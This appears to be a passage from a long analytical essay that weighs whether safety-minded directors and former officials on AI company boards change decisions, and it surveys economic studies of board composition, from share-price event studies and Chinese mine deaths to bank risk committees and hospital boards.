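Simple multiplication assumes the steps are independent, and they aren't. Experts know which test results to ask for, so they learn of more problems, and they may also win more votes because colleagues defer to them. Staff may take their worries to a director who can act on them, which counteracts managers' incentive to hide problems. An obvious danger tends to reach the board, look alarming and win votes for action, while a subtle one may fail at every step. A director's average success rate could therefore hide a very poor record on the dangers nobody else would have noticed.

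The table leaves out the sound releases that a director delays by mistake. If the director wrongly objects to 5 percent of the 90 sound releases and prevails in 30 percent of those cases, the company needlessly delays about 1.4 releases, more than the 0.9 it rightly delays. If the director prevailed three times as often, both numbers would triple. Good judgment therefore matters more in a seat with real power, because a mistaken objection there is more likely to delay a sound release.

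### One vote in seven

On a full board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, a motion to delay a release needs four votes, so one director's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split three to three. If each of those six independently has a 50 percent chance of favoring the delay (these figures are again invented), they split evenly about 31 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, which seems more realistic when managers want to launch, they split evenly about 8 percent of the time.

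A director can have far more effect by persuading colleagues than by voting. If six reluctant colleagues each have a 20 percent chance of voting for the delay, a director who is certain to vote for it gets it about 10 percent of the time. If that director's arguments raise each colleague's chance to 40 percent, the delay passes about 46 percent of the time. Real directors influence each other, so their votes aren't independent, but a seat's value probably still lies more in the discussion than in the vote. An observer who can't vote may therefore still have some influence.

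The effect of a director's vote also depends on what happens if no motion passes. An even split among six directors normally defeats a motion. That stops a release if managers need the board's approval to launch, but allows it if they can launch unless the board objects.

### What would count as evidence

Outsiders can't watch any of this, so they have to look for results, such as a delayed release, a veto, a disclosure that managers didn't want to make, or the dismissal of an executive. These show that a director had an effect only if they wouldn't have happened with a different person in the seat, or with nobody in it. That comparison isn't available, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Kolter.

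News of a delay doesn't show that a director changed a decision. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and admit customers one by one (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities and its framework required more safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited the Hugging Face attack. The company didn't say who had made the August decision (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The day before AI executives were due to meet the president, OpenAI attributed the September delay to its researchers' concerns. The committee may have influenced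 any of these delays, but each can be adequately explained without it.

The timing of an appointment can also mislead. Within three weeks of Christiano's appointment, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Hugging Face attack could explain both why the company wanted him and why it had become more cautious, so a simple before-and-after comparison could credit him for decisions the company would have made anyway.

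Comparing companies runs into a selection effect, where the companies already differed in ways that led to the appointment. A company that already takes safety seriously may be more likely to appoint a safety researcher, and it would have delayed more releases anyway. But if companies appoint respected outsiders when they are in trouble, boards with outsiders will have worse records, and the outsiders will look useless or even harmful.

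Board minutes would help, but companies rarely let outsiders read them, and they leave a lot of room for interpretation. In the Israeli minutes, the boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3 percent of issues. The directors may have been timid, or the chief executives may have proposed only what they had learned the board would accept. In 63 percent of meetings, though, the board asked for more information, took some initiative or voted differently from the chief executive at least once, so the boards look more active when we count meetings instead of issues. The sample is small, and companies part-owned by a state may not behave like an AI developer.

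Directors can influence decisions without leaving a record, and the more skilled they are at this, the less evidence they leave. A director might phone the chief executive and talk them out of a launch date, or managers might drop a plan because they expect Kolter to object.

Kolter's public statements show that a director's refusal to comment reveals little about whether a committee has acted. Fortune reported that in November 2025 he declined to tell a reporter whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. He might have given the reporter the same answer whether or not the committee had already acted, and the public learned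 of the delays only because of the lawsuit.

His testimony is much better evidence than a press release, since he gave it under oath and described specific actions. But it doesn't show what managers would have done without the committee. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, that they already wanted more time, or that the committee asks only for delays they will accept. To tell these apart, we would need to know the planned release date, what managers had recommended, and what changed after the committee's request. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its powers.

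A board's secrecy is no reason to assume that its directors have influence. The claim that a director works quietly behind the scenes is weak if no possible record could count against it. There are too few AI developers, with too short a history, for statistics to settle whether directors change decisions. In other industries, researchers can compare hundreds of boards and occasionally use a natural experiment, such as a new law that changed who sat on them for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance.

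## Statistical studies of former officials on boards

Economists have studied former officials on company boards for more than twenty years, mostly to find out whether shareholders benefit. Share prices and government contracts are easier to measure than a director's influence on a safety decision. The study that comes closest to examining safety found worrying results when it counted worker deaths at Chinese companies.

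### Which companies appoint former officials

*Do Some Outside Directors Play a Political Role?* (Agrawal and Knoeber, 2001) used the directors' biographies that 264 large American manufacturers sent to shareholders in 1988 to count the outside directors who had worked in government or for a political party. The average company had 0.73 of them on a board of about 12.

Companies with more at stake in Washington had more former officials on their boards. For boards of the same size, a company with a public affairs office in Washington had 0.53 more former officials than a company without one, or 73 percent of the average number. Companies in industries that sold more to the government or exported more also had more former officials. Those in industries with high pollution-control costs had more lawyers on their boards, but no more former officials. Agrawal and Knoeber suggest that former officials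 help a company cajole the government and lawyers help it fight back.

Some of their examples resemble appointments to AI company boards. Martin Marietta, a defense contractor, put General John Vessey on its board as soon as he retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. American Cyanamid, a drug company, had a former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs, on its board.

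Agrawal and Knoeber also looked at electric utilities in the 1990s, when states began to let customers choose their electricity supplier and the utilities stood to gain or lose a lot of money from state political decisions. Between 1988 and 1999, the average number of politically experienced directors rose from 0.51 to 0.77 at the utilities and fell from 1.02 to 0.54 at manufacturers of similar size. The difference between those changes is statistically significant, but the rise at the utilities alone is not, so the result depends heavily on the fall at the manufacturers.

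These findings fit the timing of Anthropic's appointments, which cluster around its dispute with the White House. They also show a selection effect that makes the rest of the literature harder to interpret. Companies that depend on the government appoint more former officials, and would differ from other companies even without those appointments. *Boardroom Politics Under Rising Populism* (2026) argues that a company's results, including poor ones, don't automatically lead to political appointments.

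*Politicians in the boardroom* (2018) cites Hillman (2005) and Lester and colleagues (2008) for the view that former officials on boards provide knowledge of the political system and access to it. The access should fade faster than the knowledge. An official who left ten years ago may still understand how an agency makes decisions, but many of their contacts there will have left.

### Share prices around an appointment

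The usual way to put a value on an appointment is to see what the company's shares did when investors heard about it. Shares move every day for other reasons, so economists first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, using a period before the announcement. They then calculate the abnormal return, which is the part of the change that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

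Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of the announcement, we would expect the share to rise 1.2 percent. If it rises 2 percent, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent. One such figure means little, because shares often move that much on days with no news, so economists average the abnormal returns over many appointments.

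*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) applied this method to the US Defense Department. It traced the careers of 383 people who held posts requiring Senate confirmation under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. In 85 usable cases, a listed company hired one of these people within two years of their government service. The companies' shares gained an average of 0.79 percent on the day of the announcement and 1.05 percent over two days.

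That evidence is fairly weak. Both averages are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if these hirings had no effect, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. The result also weakened when Luechinger and Moser removed the most extreme cases. They found a more robust gain when someone moved from a company into the Pentagon, where that person could do more for a former employer.

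In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) studied the boards of large American companies in the S&P 500. They found a positive abnormal return when a company nominated a politically connected director. Luechinger and Moser report that the gain averaged 0.69 percent over two days, and that comparable nominees without political connections brought no gain at the same companies. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on retirement plans, reported that the shares gained whether or not the connected nominee had relevant expertise.

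These comparisons matter because a former official might be a good director regardless of connections. If investors valued general competence, they should have welcomed the unconnected nominees too. If they valued knowledge of the business, the gain should have depended on expertise. It seems more likely that they valued the connections, although expertise is hard to judge from a biography.

Luechinger and Moser's figure for board seats alone was 1.29 percent, nearly twice Goldman and colleagues' 0.69 percent. One possible reason is that connections fade. Luechinger and Moser looked only at people who had recently left the Pentagon, while Goldman and colleagues included anyone who had ever held a high political post. But the samples differ in other ways, and Luechinger and Moser say only that the two estimates are roughly similar. If connections do fade, Nakasone, who joined OpenAI within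 months of leaving the NSA, had far more access to offer than Bernanke, who joined Anthropic's trust twelve years after leaving the Federal Reserve.

The pattern also appears outside the United States and outside defense. Luechinger and Moser (2020) found positive abnormal returns when companies hired former members of the European Commission. These hires are closer to the case of a former regulator, because the Commission's decisions have large consequences for companies.

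### What a share price leaves out

An abnormal return measures what investors expect, and they may be wrong. It also captures only the surprise in an announcement, so an appointment that investors already expected may not move the share price. Companies often name directors at annual meetings, where they also announce profits and dividends. Luechinger and Moser started with 109 corporate hirings and had 85 left after they removed cases with other company news or with shares that traded too thinly.

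A more basic problem is that neither a rise nor a fall in a company's share price would show whether an appointment was good for AI safety. Suppose OpenAI had listed shares and they fell when it appointed Kolter. Investors might have expected him to delay profitable models, which would be a good sign for safety. If the shares rose, investors might have expected him to prevent a ruinous accident, or to impress regulators without changing anything.

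A company that sells to the Pentagon gains from an employee who understands what the Pentagon needs, even if nobody does anyone a favor. Luechinger and Moser therefore go too far when they write that it's hard to think of explanations for higher expected returns other than conflicts of interest. Their method can't separate the two explanations, and they acknowledge that it doesn't identify a particular reason for the gain.

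Economists can't yet use the method on the companies that matter most here. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic's began trading in November 2026, after all the appointments described earlier. Meta and Alphabet are listed but have made only a handful of these appointments, far too few for a useful average.

### When the connection changes and the board stays the same

Elections let economists avoid part of the selection effect, because a board's members are the same the day before and the day after, but some of their friends have gained or lost power. Goldman and colleagues used the presidential election of 2000, which took weeks to settle. Companies with boards connected to the Republicans gained value after George W. Bush won, and those connected to the Democrats lost value. Marketplace's *Political ties boost bottom lines* (2008) reported research that found an average gain of 4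 percent for companies with former Republican lawmakers on their boards, and more for government contractors. The pattern reversed in 2001, when one senator left the Republican Party, giving the Democrats control of the Senate.

A gain of 4 percent seems too large for one or two directors to have caused. Companies that expected to do well under Republicans may have been more likely to appoint Republicans, and investors might have bought their shares after Bush's victory regardless of who was on the board. Goldman and colleagues' result for nominations doesn't have this problem, and it is much smaller.

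Other studies of the same kind found little effect. *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?* (Janssen, 2014) repeated the test on the 2005 German election, when Angela Merkel replaced Gerhard Schröder, and found that political connections had little impact on companies' value. Luechinger and Moser describe earlier work which found that important news about Vice President Dick Cheney, including news about his health, had no significant effect on the shares of companies tied to him.

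A politician's death is another event that a company doesn't choose. In *Sudden Deaths*, Faccio and Parsley studied sudden deaths of politicians around the world since 1973 and found that connected companies lost 2 percent of their market value. But they counted a company as connected if its headquarters were in the politician's hometown, which is quite different from having the politician on the board.

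Changes in the rules for directors give more direct evidence of the effect of appointments. *Political access boosts company performance* (Homroy, 2019) describes a study by Homroy and Colin Green of British companies whose directors included members of parliament. Nearly half of the 50 largest listed companies had a connection with a sitting member. Using a policy change of May 2002, the two economists concluded that these connections brought companies significant benefits. But these directors were still in office, so they could do things for a company that a former official can't.

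In October 2013, a Chinese Communist Party order, Rule 18, created a more drastic natural experiment by forcing officials off company boards. Directors can ordinarily leave because the company is in trouble or because they have fallen out with the chief executive, but these officials had to leave for a reason unrelated to their company's performance. Economists can therefore compare companies that lost an official with similar companies that had none, before and after the order.

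The share price alone doesn't show what the officials had been doing, because a fall could mean that the company had lost either access to government or a useful monitor. The quality of its accounts would help to tell these apart. If the accounts got worse after the official left, the official had probably been monitoring the managers, but if they improved, the official's connections may have been protecting managers from scrutiny. Rule 18 also came during a broad anti-corruption campaign, which could have hurt well-connected companies even if their directors had stayed.

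### Government contracts and other favors

Government contracts are a more direct measure than share prices because the government itself awards them. In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013) studied the 1994 congressional elections, in which control of both the House and the Senate changed. Afterward, companies with boards connected to the winning party received significantly more in government contracts, and those connected to the losing party received less. The result held after they accounted for industry.

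The change after the election is good evidence that access matters. A director who knows how the government buys things still knows it after their party loses, so if companies were gaining only from this knowledge, the election shouldn't have made much difference. Part of the change could still have come from the new Congress preferring to spend money on things that companies with Republican directors happened to sell.

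Several other studies have similar findings. The published version of Luechinger and Moser's Pentagon paper, *The value of the revolving door* (2014), adds that political connections increased the volume of procurement. An international study, *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, found that defense contracts were worth around 40 percent more when a company's management included former military personnel from the country awarding the contract. Wasson and Quinn (2024), in *Bringing home the bacon*, found that companies were more likely to receive COVID contracts if they had directors with government experience, though this correlation may reflect the selection effect that Agrawal and Knoeber found.

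Political connections don't always benefit shareholders. *The Cost of Political Connections*, published in the Review of Finance, reports that companies with politically connected chief executives had a return on assets 1 to 2 percent lower than unconnected companies. The study examined whether companies opened plants and hired workers around re-election campaigns, when this would help a politician. Favors can therefore also run from the company to the government, including when an AI developer appoints someone with friends in the White House.

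Political connections may also make directors less afraid of getting caught for insider trading. *Political Connections and Insider Trading* (Bourveau, Coulomb and Sangnier, 2014) compares directors of French companies before and after the 2007 presidential election. When directors who were friends or donors of the new president disclosed share purchases, the abnormal returns were larger than for other directors' purchases. Bourveau and colleagues take this as a sign that the connected directors were more likely to trade on private information, perhaps because they felt protected. These directors weren't former officials, but appointing former officials raises much the same concern about enforcement.

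### Worker deaths in China

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) is a study of whether politically connected companies are more dangerous to work for. It covers listed Chinese companies in industries such as coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. The data include 1,332 deaths over 1,475 company-years (a company-year is one company observed for one year).

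Fisman and Wang counted a company as connected only if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice mayor of the city where it was located, or had held a provincial or national post of at least that rank. They chose this rank because such a person would outrank the local safety authorities. Ordinary outside directors didn't count. More than 90 percent of the connected executives came from city government.

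| Measure | Connected companies | Unconnected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 employees each year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths* | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year with deaths* | 16% | 15.8% |
| Chance of an environmental fine in a year* | 7.1% | 17.0% |

*Only companies that gained or lost a connection during the period.

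The raw death rate was three and a half times as high at connected companies as at unconnected ones. Some of that gap could come from differences in size, industry or region. After adjusting for these, Fisman and Wang put the rate at two to three times as high, depending on the sample. Their earlier draft (2013) had put it at five times.

They also compared each company's death rate when it had a connected executive with its rate when it didn't. The rate was higher with a connected executive, by about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 employees a year. This comparison rules out explanations based on permanent features of the company, such as an unusually deep mine. The estimate combines companies that gained a connected executive with companies that lost one, so it doesn't isolate what happens when such a person leaves.

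The evidence from departures is also hard to interpret because the accidents often came first. Among connected companies, 64 percent were still connected a year later if nobody had died, compared with 45 percent if somebody had. A company will probably be more careful for a while after a fatal accident, whoever runs it, so some of the improvement after a connected executive left may have been a response to the accident. In 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the executives took other senior jobs.

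### How connections might make a company more dangerous

Fisman and Wang think companies with connected executives can skip costly safety measures because inspectors leave them alone. In their model, a regulator weighs the cost of an inspection against the damage to their own career if workers die.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an unsafe company has a 10 percent chance of a fatal accident in each of two years, but becomes safe after a first accident because everybody is watching. The chance of an accident over the two years is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 percent. If an accident would do 100 points of harm to the regulator's career, the expected harm is 19 points. Inspecting an ordinary company makes sense if it does the regulator only 5 points of harm. But annoying a former mayor might do 30, so the regulator leaves the former mayor's company alone, and the company can save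 money on safety.

If the government doubles the career damage from an accident, the expected damage rises to 38 points, more than the 30 the regulator would lose by confronting the former mayor. The regulator was already willing to inspect ordinary companies, so the change matters most for connected ones.

During the study period, some Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed safety targets. In those provinces, the death rate after the change was 86 percent lower at politically connected companies and 30 percent lower at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across the whole sample anyway, and the provinces chose when to act, but neither fact easily explains why connected companies improved so much more. Connected companies also received fewer environmental fines after the rules came in. Fisman and Wang suspect that these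 companies had started using their connections to get away with pollution instead.

The inspection data also fit the explanation, though less firmly. In the sample of companies that gained or lost connections, connected companies had no reported major safety violations in years without deaths. Such reports were also rare at unconnected companies, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The difference disappeared after a death, which suggests that connections kept inspectors away beforehand but didn't protect the company once workers had died. Investors seem to have thought the same, since shares in connected companies fell about 8 percent more than shares in unconnected ones in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

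Fisman and Wang considered several other explanations for the gap in deaths. Connected companies were more profitable, which counts against the idea that their executives were bad managers. The gap was just as clear for accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide, so more honest reporting by connected companies is unlikely to explain it. Shares in connected companies also did worse than others after an accident. They should have held up better if the companies had hired former mayors because they expected accidents and wanted help with the aftermath.

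These findings don't prove cause and effect, as Fisman and Wang say, because companies choose their executives. But they found the pattern in deaths, fines, profits and share prices, and it would take several separate coincidences to produce all of those results.

### From Chinese mines to American AI companies

We can infer very little about AI companies from the size of the effect. The Chinese executives ran their companies day to day and could cut a safety budget themselves. Nakasone and Liddell each have a vote on a board that meets a few times a year, and Anthropic's trustees have no board vote. The two cases closest to the Chinese executives are Cuéllar and Powell McCormick, who moved from oversight roles into management.

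The regulators also differ. A Chinese safety bureau had a rulebook and the power to fine companies or close them, and it often answered to local officials who wanted economic growth. An American AI developer doesn't face a local inspector whom its new director used to outrank. American politicians also have to worry about reporters, courts and opponents. Do, Lee and colleagues, who studied close elections to Congress, emphasize that scrutiny discourages members from favoring their friends' companies. Scrutiny probably has less effect in technical matters that few reporters can follow, such as testing AI models.

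The mechanism in these studies applies to AI companies better than the numbers do. It requires an official who has some discretion over a company and a reason not to upset someone who works there. The nearest American case is Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation while serving on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His recusal removes the most direct route for influence, but his colleagues at the center may still wonder how he would feel about a harsh report on OpenAI. There is no evidence that this has happened, and such an outspoken critic of the industry would be an odd choice for a company that wanted someone to protect it quietly.

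AI companies may also have less need to avoid enforcement, because many of the rules are still unwritten. A former official could help them more by influencing what the rules require. Fisman and Wang's method would not detect this influence, because a company that has helped weaken a rule doesn't need to break it.

This research suggests that if former officials were shielding AI developers, government evaluators would find fewer problems at connected companies than at others before an accident, and about as many afterward. There are too few developers to test this statistically, but evaluators could at least publish how often they test each company and what they find. The Chinese provinces' experience suggests that giving regulators strong reasons to act may help more than controlling who sits on boards.

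This literature mainly supports one of the four aims that companies give for these appointments, which is standing, and only with the government. Investors expect connected directors to be valuable, and companies connected to those in power win more contracts, though the effects are small or absent in some studies. The studies offer little support for the aim of technical knowledge, since shares rose whether or not the new director had relevant expertise. They barely cover experience in a crisis or independence from management, so they give no reason to think that former officials are bad at either. They do give some reason to worry that a well-connected company will face weaker outside oversight, even if its board asks better questions.

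## Statistical studies of academics and specialists on boards

Economists have found more signs of useful expertise among professors on American boards than among former officials. Francis, Hasan and Wu (2015), in *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*, found that companies with academic directors performed better than those without. In a working-paper version, Francis and colleagues (2014) reported that academics sat on the boards of around 40 percent of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, between 1998 and 2011.

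The companies with academics on their boards also made better acquisitions and had more patents. They had lower discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' accounting judgments and that managers can use to make a bad year look better. Francis and colleagues conclude that professors both advise managers and monitor them.

The link between academic directors and company performance comes from professors without administrative jobs. Deans and university presidents may have less time to read a company's papers, or companies may choose them more for their contacts. The link may therefore not apply to Hennessy, Stubbs and Kolter at the AI companies, who have all held administrative posts.

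A professor's subject also seems to matter. In an earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Academics on Corporate Boards Increase Profits* (2013), academics with business-related degrees had the strongest link with performance. A finance professor's ability to spot a bad merger may therefore explain more of the result than an engineer's understanding of the product.

Investors do seem to value technical expertise in academic directors, though. White, Woidtke and colleagues (2014), in *Appointments of academic directors*, studied why companies appoint academics and how share prices respond. The companies tended to be small or medium-sized and to be expanding their boards. They appeared to appoint professors of science, medicine and engineering for their expertise, and investors reacted favorably. They appeared to appoint university administrators for their networks,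 and investors' reaction depended on the administrator's affiliation. For former officials, by contrast, relevant expertise seemed to make no difference to the share price.

The selection effect is a problem here too, since a profitable company with a big research budget can attract a professor more easily and would have had more patents anyway. Zhu's *Two Essays on Corporate Governance* partly avoids this problem by comparing companies where an academic director died with companies where another director died. Citation-weighted patent applications fell 30.7 percent at the companies that lost an academic, relative to the others.

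That is decent evidence that a professor can contribute technical knowledge as a director. But the evidence is about invention, and helping an AI developer invent faster doesn't necessarily make it safer.

### Ratings, conduct and university ties

Cho and colleagues (2017), as reported in *Impact of professor‐directors on Chinese firms' environmental performance*, found that companies with academic directors had higher social responsibility ratings for community donations, employee benefits and commitment to diversity. ESSEC Knowledge, a business school's magazine, connects the result to professors' higher standards of professional ethics.

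The outcome measured here is a rating, which can rise without much change in a company's conduct. A company can earn points by giving money to a local museum or by describing its policies more fully. None of the three categories covers whether a company's products hurt anyone. An AI developer with a professor on its board could score well on all three while releasing a model it hadn't tested properly.

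Two other findings bear more directly on conduct, though neither concerns physical harm. The lower accruals in Francis and colleagues' study suggest that managers were less inclined to manipulate the accounts. *Business Professors in the Boardroom* (2021) found that business professors on Chinese boards protected small shareholders from managers and controlling shareholders acting together. The same companies invested less efficiently, which the paper attributes to the professors' lack of industry experience. That might be an acceptable trade-off for safety, because a professor who restrains insiders will sometimes stop a good project too.

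Professors also have ties that the formal rules on independence miss. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes a Delaware case in which shareholders of the software company Oracle sued some of its directors on the company's behalf. A committee of two Stanford professors had to decide what to do about the suit. One defendant was another Stanford professor, who had taught a member of the committee. Another was a Stanford alumnus who had directed millions of dollars in donations to the university. Oracle's chief executive had also given Stanford millions and was considering giving more. In 2003 the court doubted that the committee was impartial and refused its request to dismiss the suit, although the two professors could still have counted as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules.

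AI developers have similar ties to universities, which want money, computing power and access to models. Stubbs's role in getting Harvard access to Claude is a much weaker tie than those in the Oracle case, but a check for shares and salaries wouldn't reveal either.

A director's expertise can create a tie to the chief executive. Tung reports that Hwang and Kim studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and recorded whether independent directors shared the chief executive's university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry. Directors who shared important parts of that background were worse monitors on several measures. Among companies where everyone on the audit committee was formally independent, chief executives' bonuses were $734,000 higher when at least one committee member had such a shared background, in a sample where the average bonus was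 $2.6 million.

Tung points out that Hwang and Kim didn't account for some other kinds of influence, such as whether the chief executive had helped to pick the director. Still, they counted a shared discipline as a tie, and the people best able to question an AI founder about a model have usually trained in the founder's field.

### When outsiders help and when they do harm

For years economists couldn't find a reliable link between the number of independent directors and a company's performance, partly because companies in trouble often add outsiders. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used a natural experiment to avoid this selection effect.

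Between 1999 and 2003, new stock exchange rules and the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act required American listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. The exchanges then required most of the full board to be independent. Some companies already met these standards in 2000, while others had to add independent directors. Duchin and colleagues compared how the two groups' performance changed between 2000 and 2005.

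On average, the extra outsiders had no significant effect, but the results differed when the researchers separated companies by how hard it was for an outsider to learn about them. They measured this with the forecasts of stock analysts, who study companies for investors. A company counted as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it, agreed with each other and predicted its profits accurately.

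Tung gives the results for a 10 percent increase in the percentage of independent directors, which is about one more seat on a board of ten.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies where information was cheapest | Quarter where it was costliest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q* | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

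*The market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them.

These are large effects for one seat, and they roughly cancel out, which may be why earlier researchers found no effect. They also fit the theory that a director's value depends on what they know. An outside director who understands the business can stop a chief executive's pet project, while one who doesn't may block a good plan or approve a bad one. Companies seem only slightly aware of this. By one estimate, the share of independent directors was 2.7 percent lower where information was hardest to get than where it was easiest.

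An AI developer seems to be a company where information is hard to get, since even its own researchers can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Based on these figures, a distinguished outsider with no way to learn what is going on might make the company less well run.

I wouldn't push the comparison too far, because analysts forecast profits.

A company with steady orders could be easy to forecast even if few of its directors understood what it sold. Directors also see papers that analysts never do. Performance here means returns to shareholders, so a board that gave up profit to avoid a disaster would count as a failure.

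Tung adds that managers partly control how much outsiders can find out. This part of the result is encouraging for AI developers, because they could make information easier to get by letting directors question researchers without managers present, or by paying outside evaluators to report to the board.

Duchin and colleagues looked for an effect of directors' financial expertise, academic affiliation, and work as an executive or consultant elsewhere on company performance, and found none that was statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with Francis and colleagues' results. But academic affiliation covers historians as well as professors of machine learning, so the test doesn't measure how much it helps for directors to understand the company's own technology.

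### Experts and risk managers at banks

Banks are a useful comparison because their business is taking risks, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 showed which of them had misjudged those risks. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In an earlier draft, Minton and colleagues (2010) found that this underperformance was greater at larger banks.

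Minton and colleagues think the experts supported the risks because shareholders stood to gain, which was a defensible view until the crisis. They report that powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve whatever they wanted doesn't explain the results. If the experts were backing the risks for shareholders' benefit, they may have fully understood them.

Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, similarly found that more financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. They suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

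The lesson for AI depends on the director's expertise. A banker mostly knows how to make money by taking risks, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be someone who knows how to build more powerful models. Kolter and Christiano have spent much of their careers studying how models fail, which is closer to a risk manager's training.

Evidence from the crisis is much more favourable to risk managers than to expert directors. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. In a 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli say they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies.

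The two results are compatible. Directors who knew finance accepted more risk, while banks with a strong department for measuring and limiting risk took less. But the selection effect applies here too, because a cautious bank is more likely to build such a department.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it possible to test this. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks on either side of a threshold, since a bank with $11 billion in assets should otherwise be much like one with $9 billion. They also compared changes at banks that had to comply with changes at other banks. They found no evidence that the committee or the officer affected risk.

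The result for chief risk officers is less certain. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there were too few banks near $50 billion to compare those on either side of that threshold, so the result is based on changes over time. According to Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, banks did start paying more attention to risk, but the increase was unrelated to the requirements.

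This finding has several possible explanations. A bank that doesn't want a risk committee can set up a weak one. Other regulation after the crisis may have already removed the worst risks, leaving the committees little to do. Or a board that understands its risks better may decide it can safely take more of them. Whichever explanation is right, a law requiring every AI developer to create a safety committee might achieve very little unless it also gave the committee the means to do its job.

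### Hospital boards and patient deaths

Hospital studies come closest to the question of safety, because researchers can count deaths. The review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarizes a survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues (2009). The survey compared what boards did with a percentage score for the care patients received and a mortality score adjusted for how sick the patients were. A lower mortality score is better.

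| Board practice | Care score with / without it | Mortality score with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on the agenda of board meetings | 83.2% / 78.5% | 6.5 / 8.6 |
| A board committee on quality | 83.8% / 80.2% | 6.2 / 7.9 |
| Strategic goals for improving quality | 82.8% / 80.3% | 6.6 / 7.9 |
| Executives' evaluations linked to quality and safety | 83.1% / 80.4% | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Reports to the board on corrective action after adverse events* | 82.5% / 81.8% | 7.0 / 6.6 |

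*Jiang and colleagues found no significant link for this practice.

The largest difference in mortality was associated with having quality on the board's agenda. Receiving reports of corrective action after something had gone wrong made no clear difference, perhaps because the board could do little by then. Hospitals with more accidents may also send their boards more of these reports, which would hide any benefit.

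The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* cites work by the physician Ashish Jha on how hospital boards evaluate chief executives. Higher-quality hospitals were twice as likely to emphasize quality in those evaluations. A chief executive who expects questions from the board about infections has a reason to check with ward managers beforehand.

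Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, looked for that link between boards, front-line management and the quality of care. They surveyed hospitals in the United States and England about their boards and managers, and compared the answers with measures of care quality. Hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest, according to Relias Media. Better-managed hospitals also tended to provide better care.

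Other explanations are plausible. A rich hospital can afford good managers, good doctors and a board with time to read reports. A board may also enjoy discussing quality more when the results are good. Tsai and colleagues' work shows that board attention to quality, good management and good clinical results go together, but how boards affect clinical results is still unclear, as HealthLeaders Media noted. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the Dodd-Frank test on hospitals.

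### Knowledge, responsibility and staff

A company that says its board has safety expertise could mean that a director knows the subject, that the board has asked someone to oversee safety, or that the board has staff who report to it. These are easy to confuse because an appointment like Kolter's to OpenAI's safety committee involves both of the first two.

The evidence is strongest for having a board oversee safety, provided that the board spends time on it. The hospital studies cover hundreds of organizations, include deaths among their outcomes, and identify specific practices that other boards could copy. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the Dodd-Frank results are a strong reason not to assume that a committee will work just because it exists.

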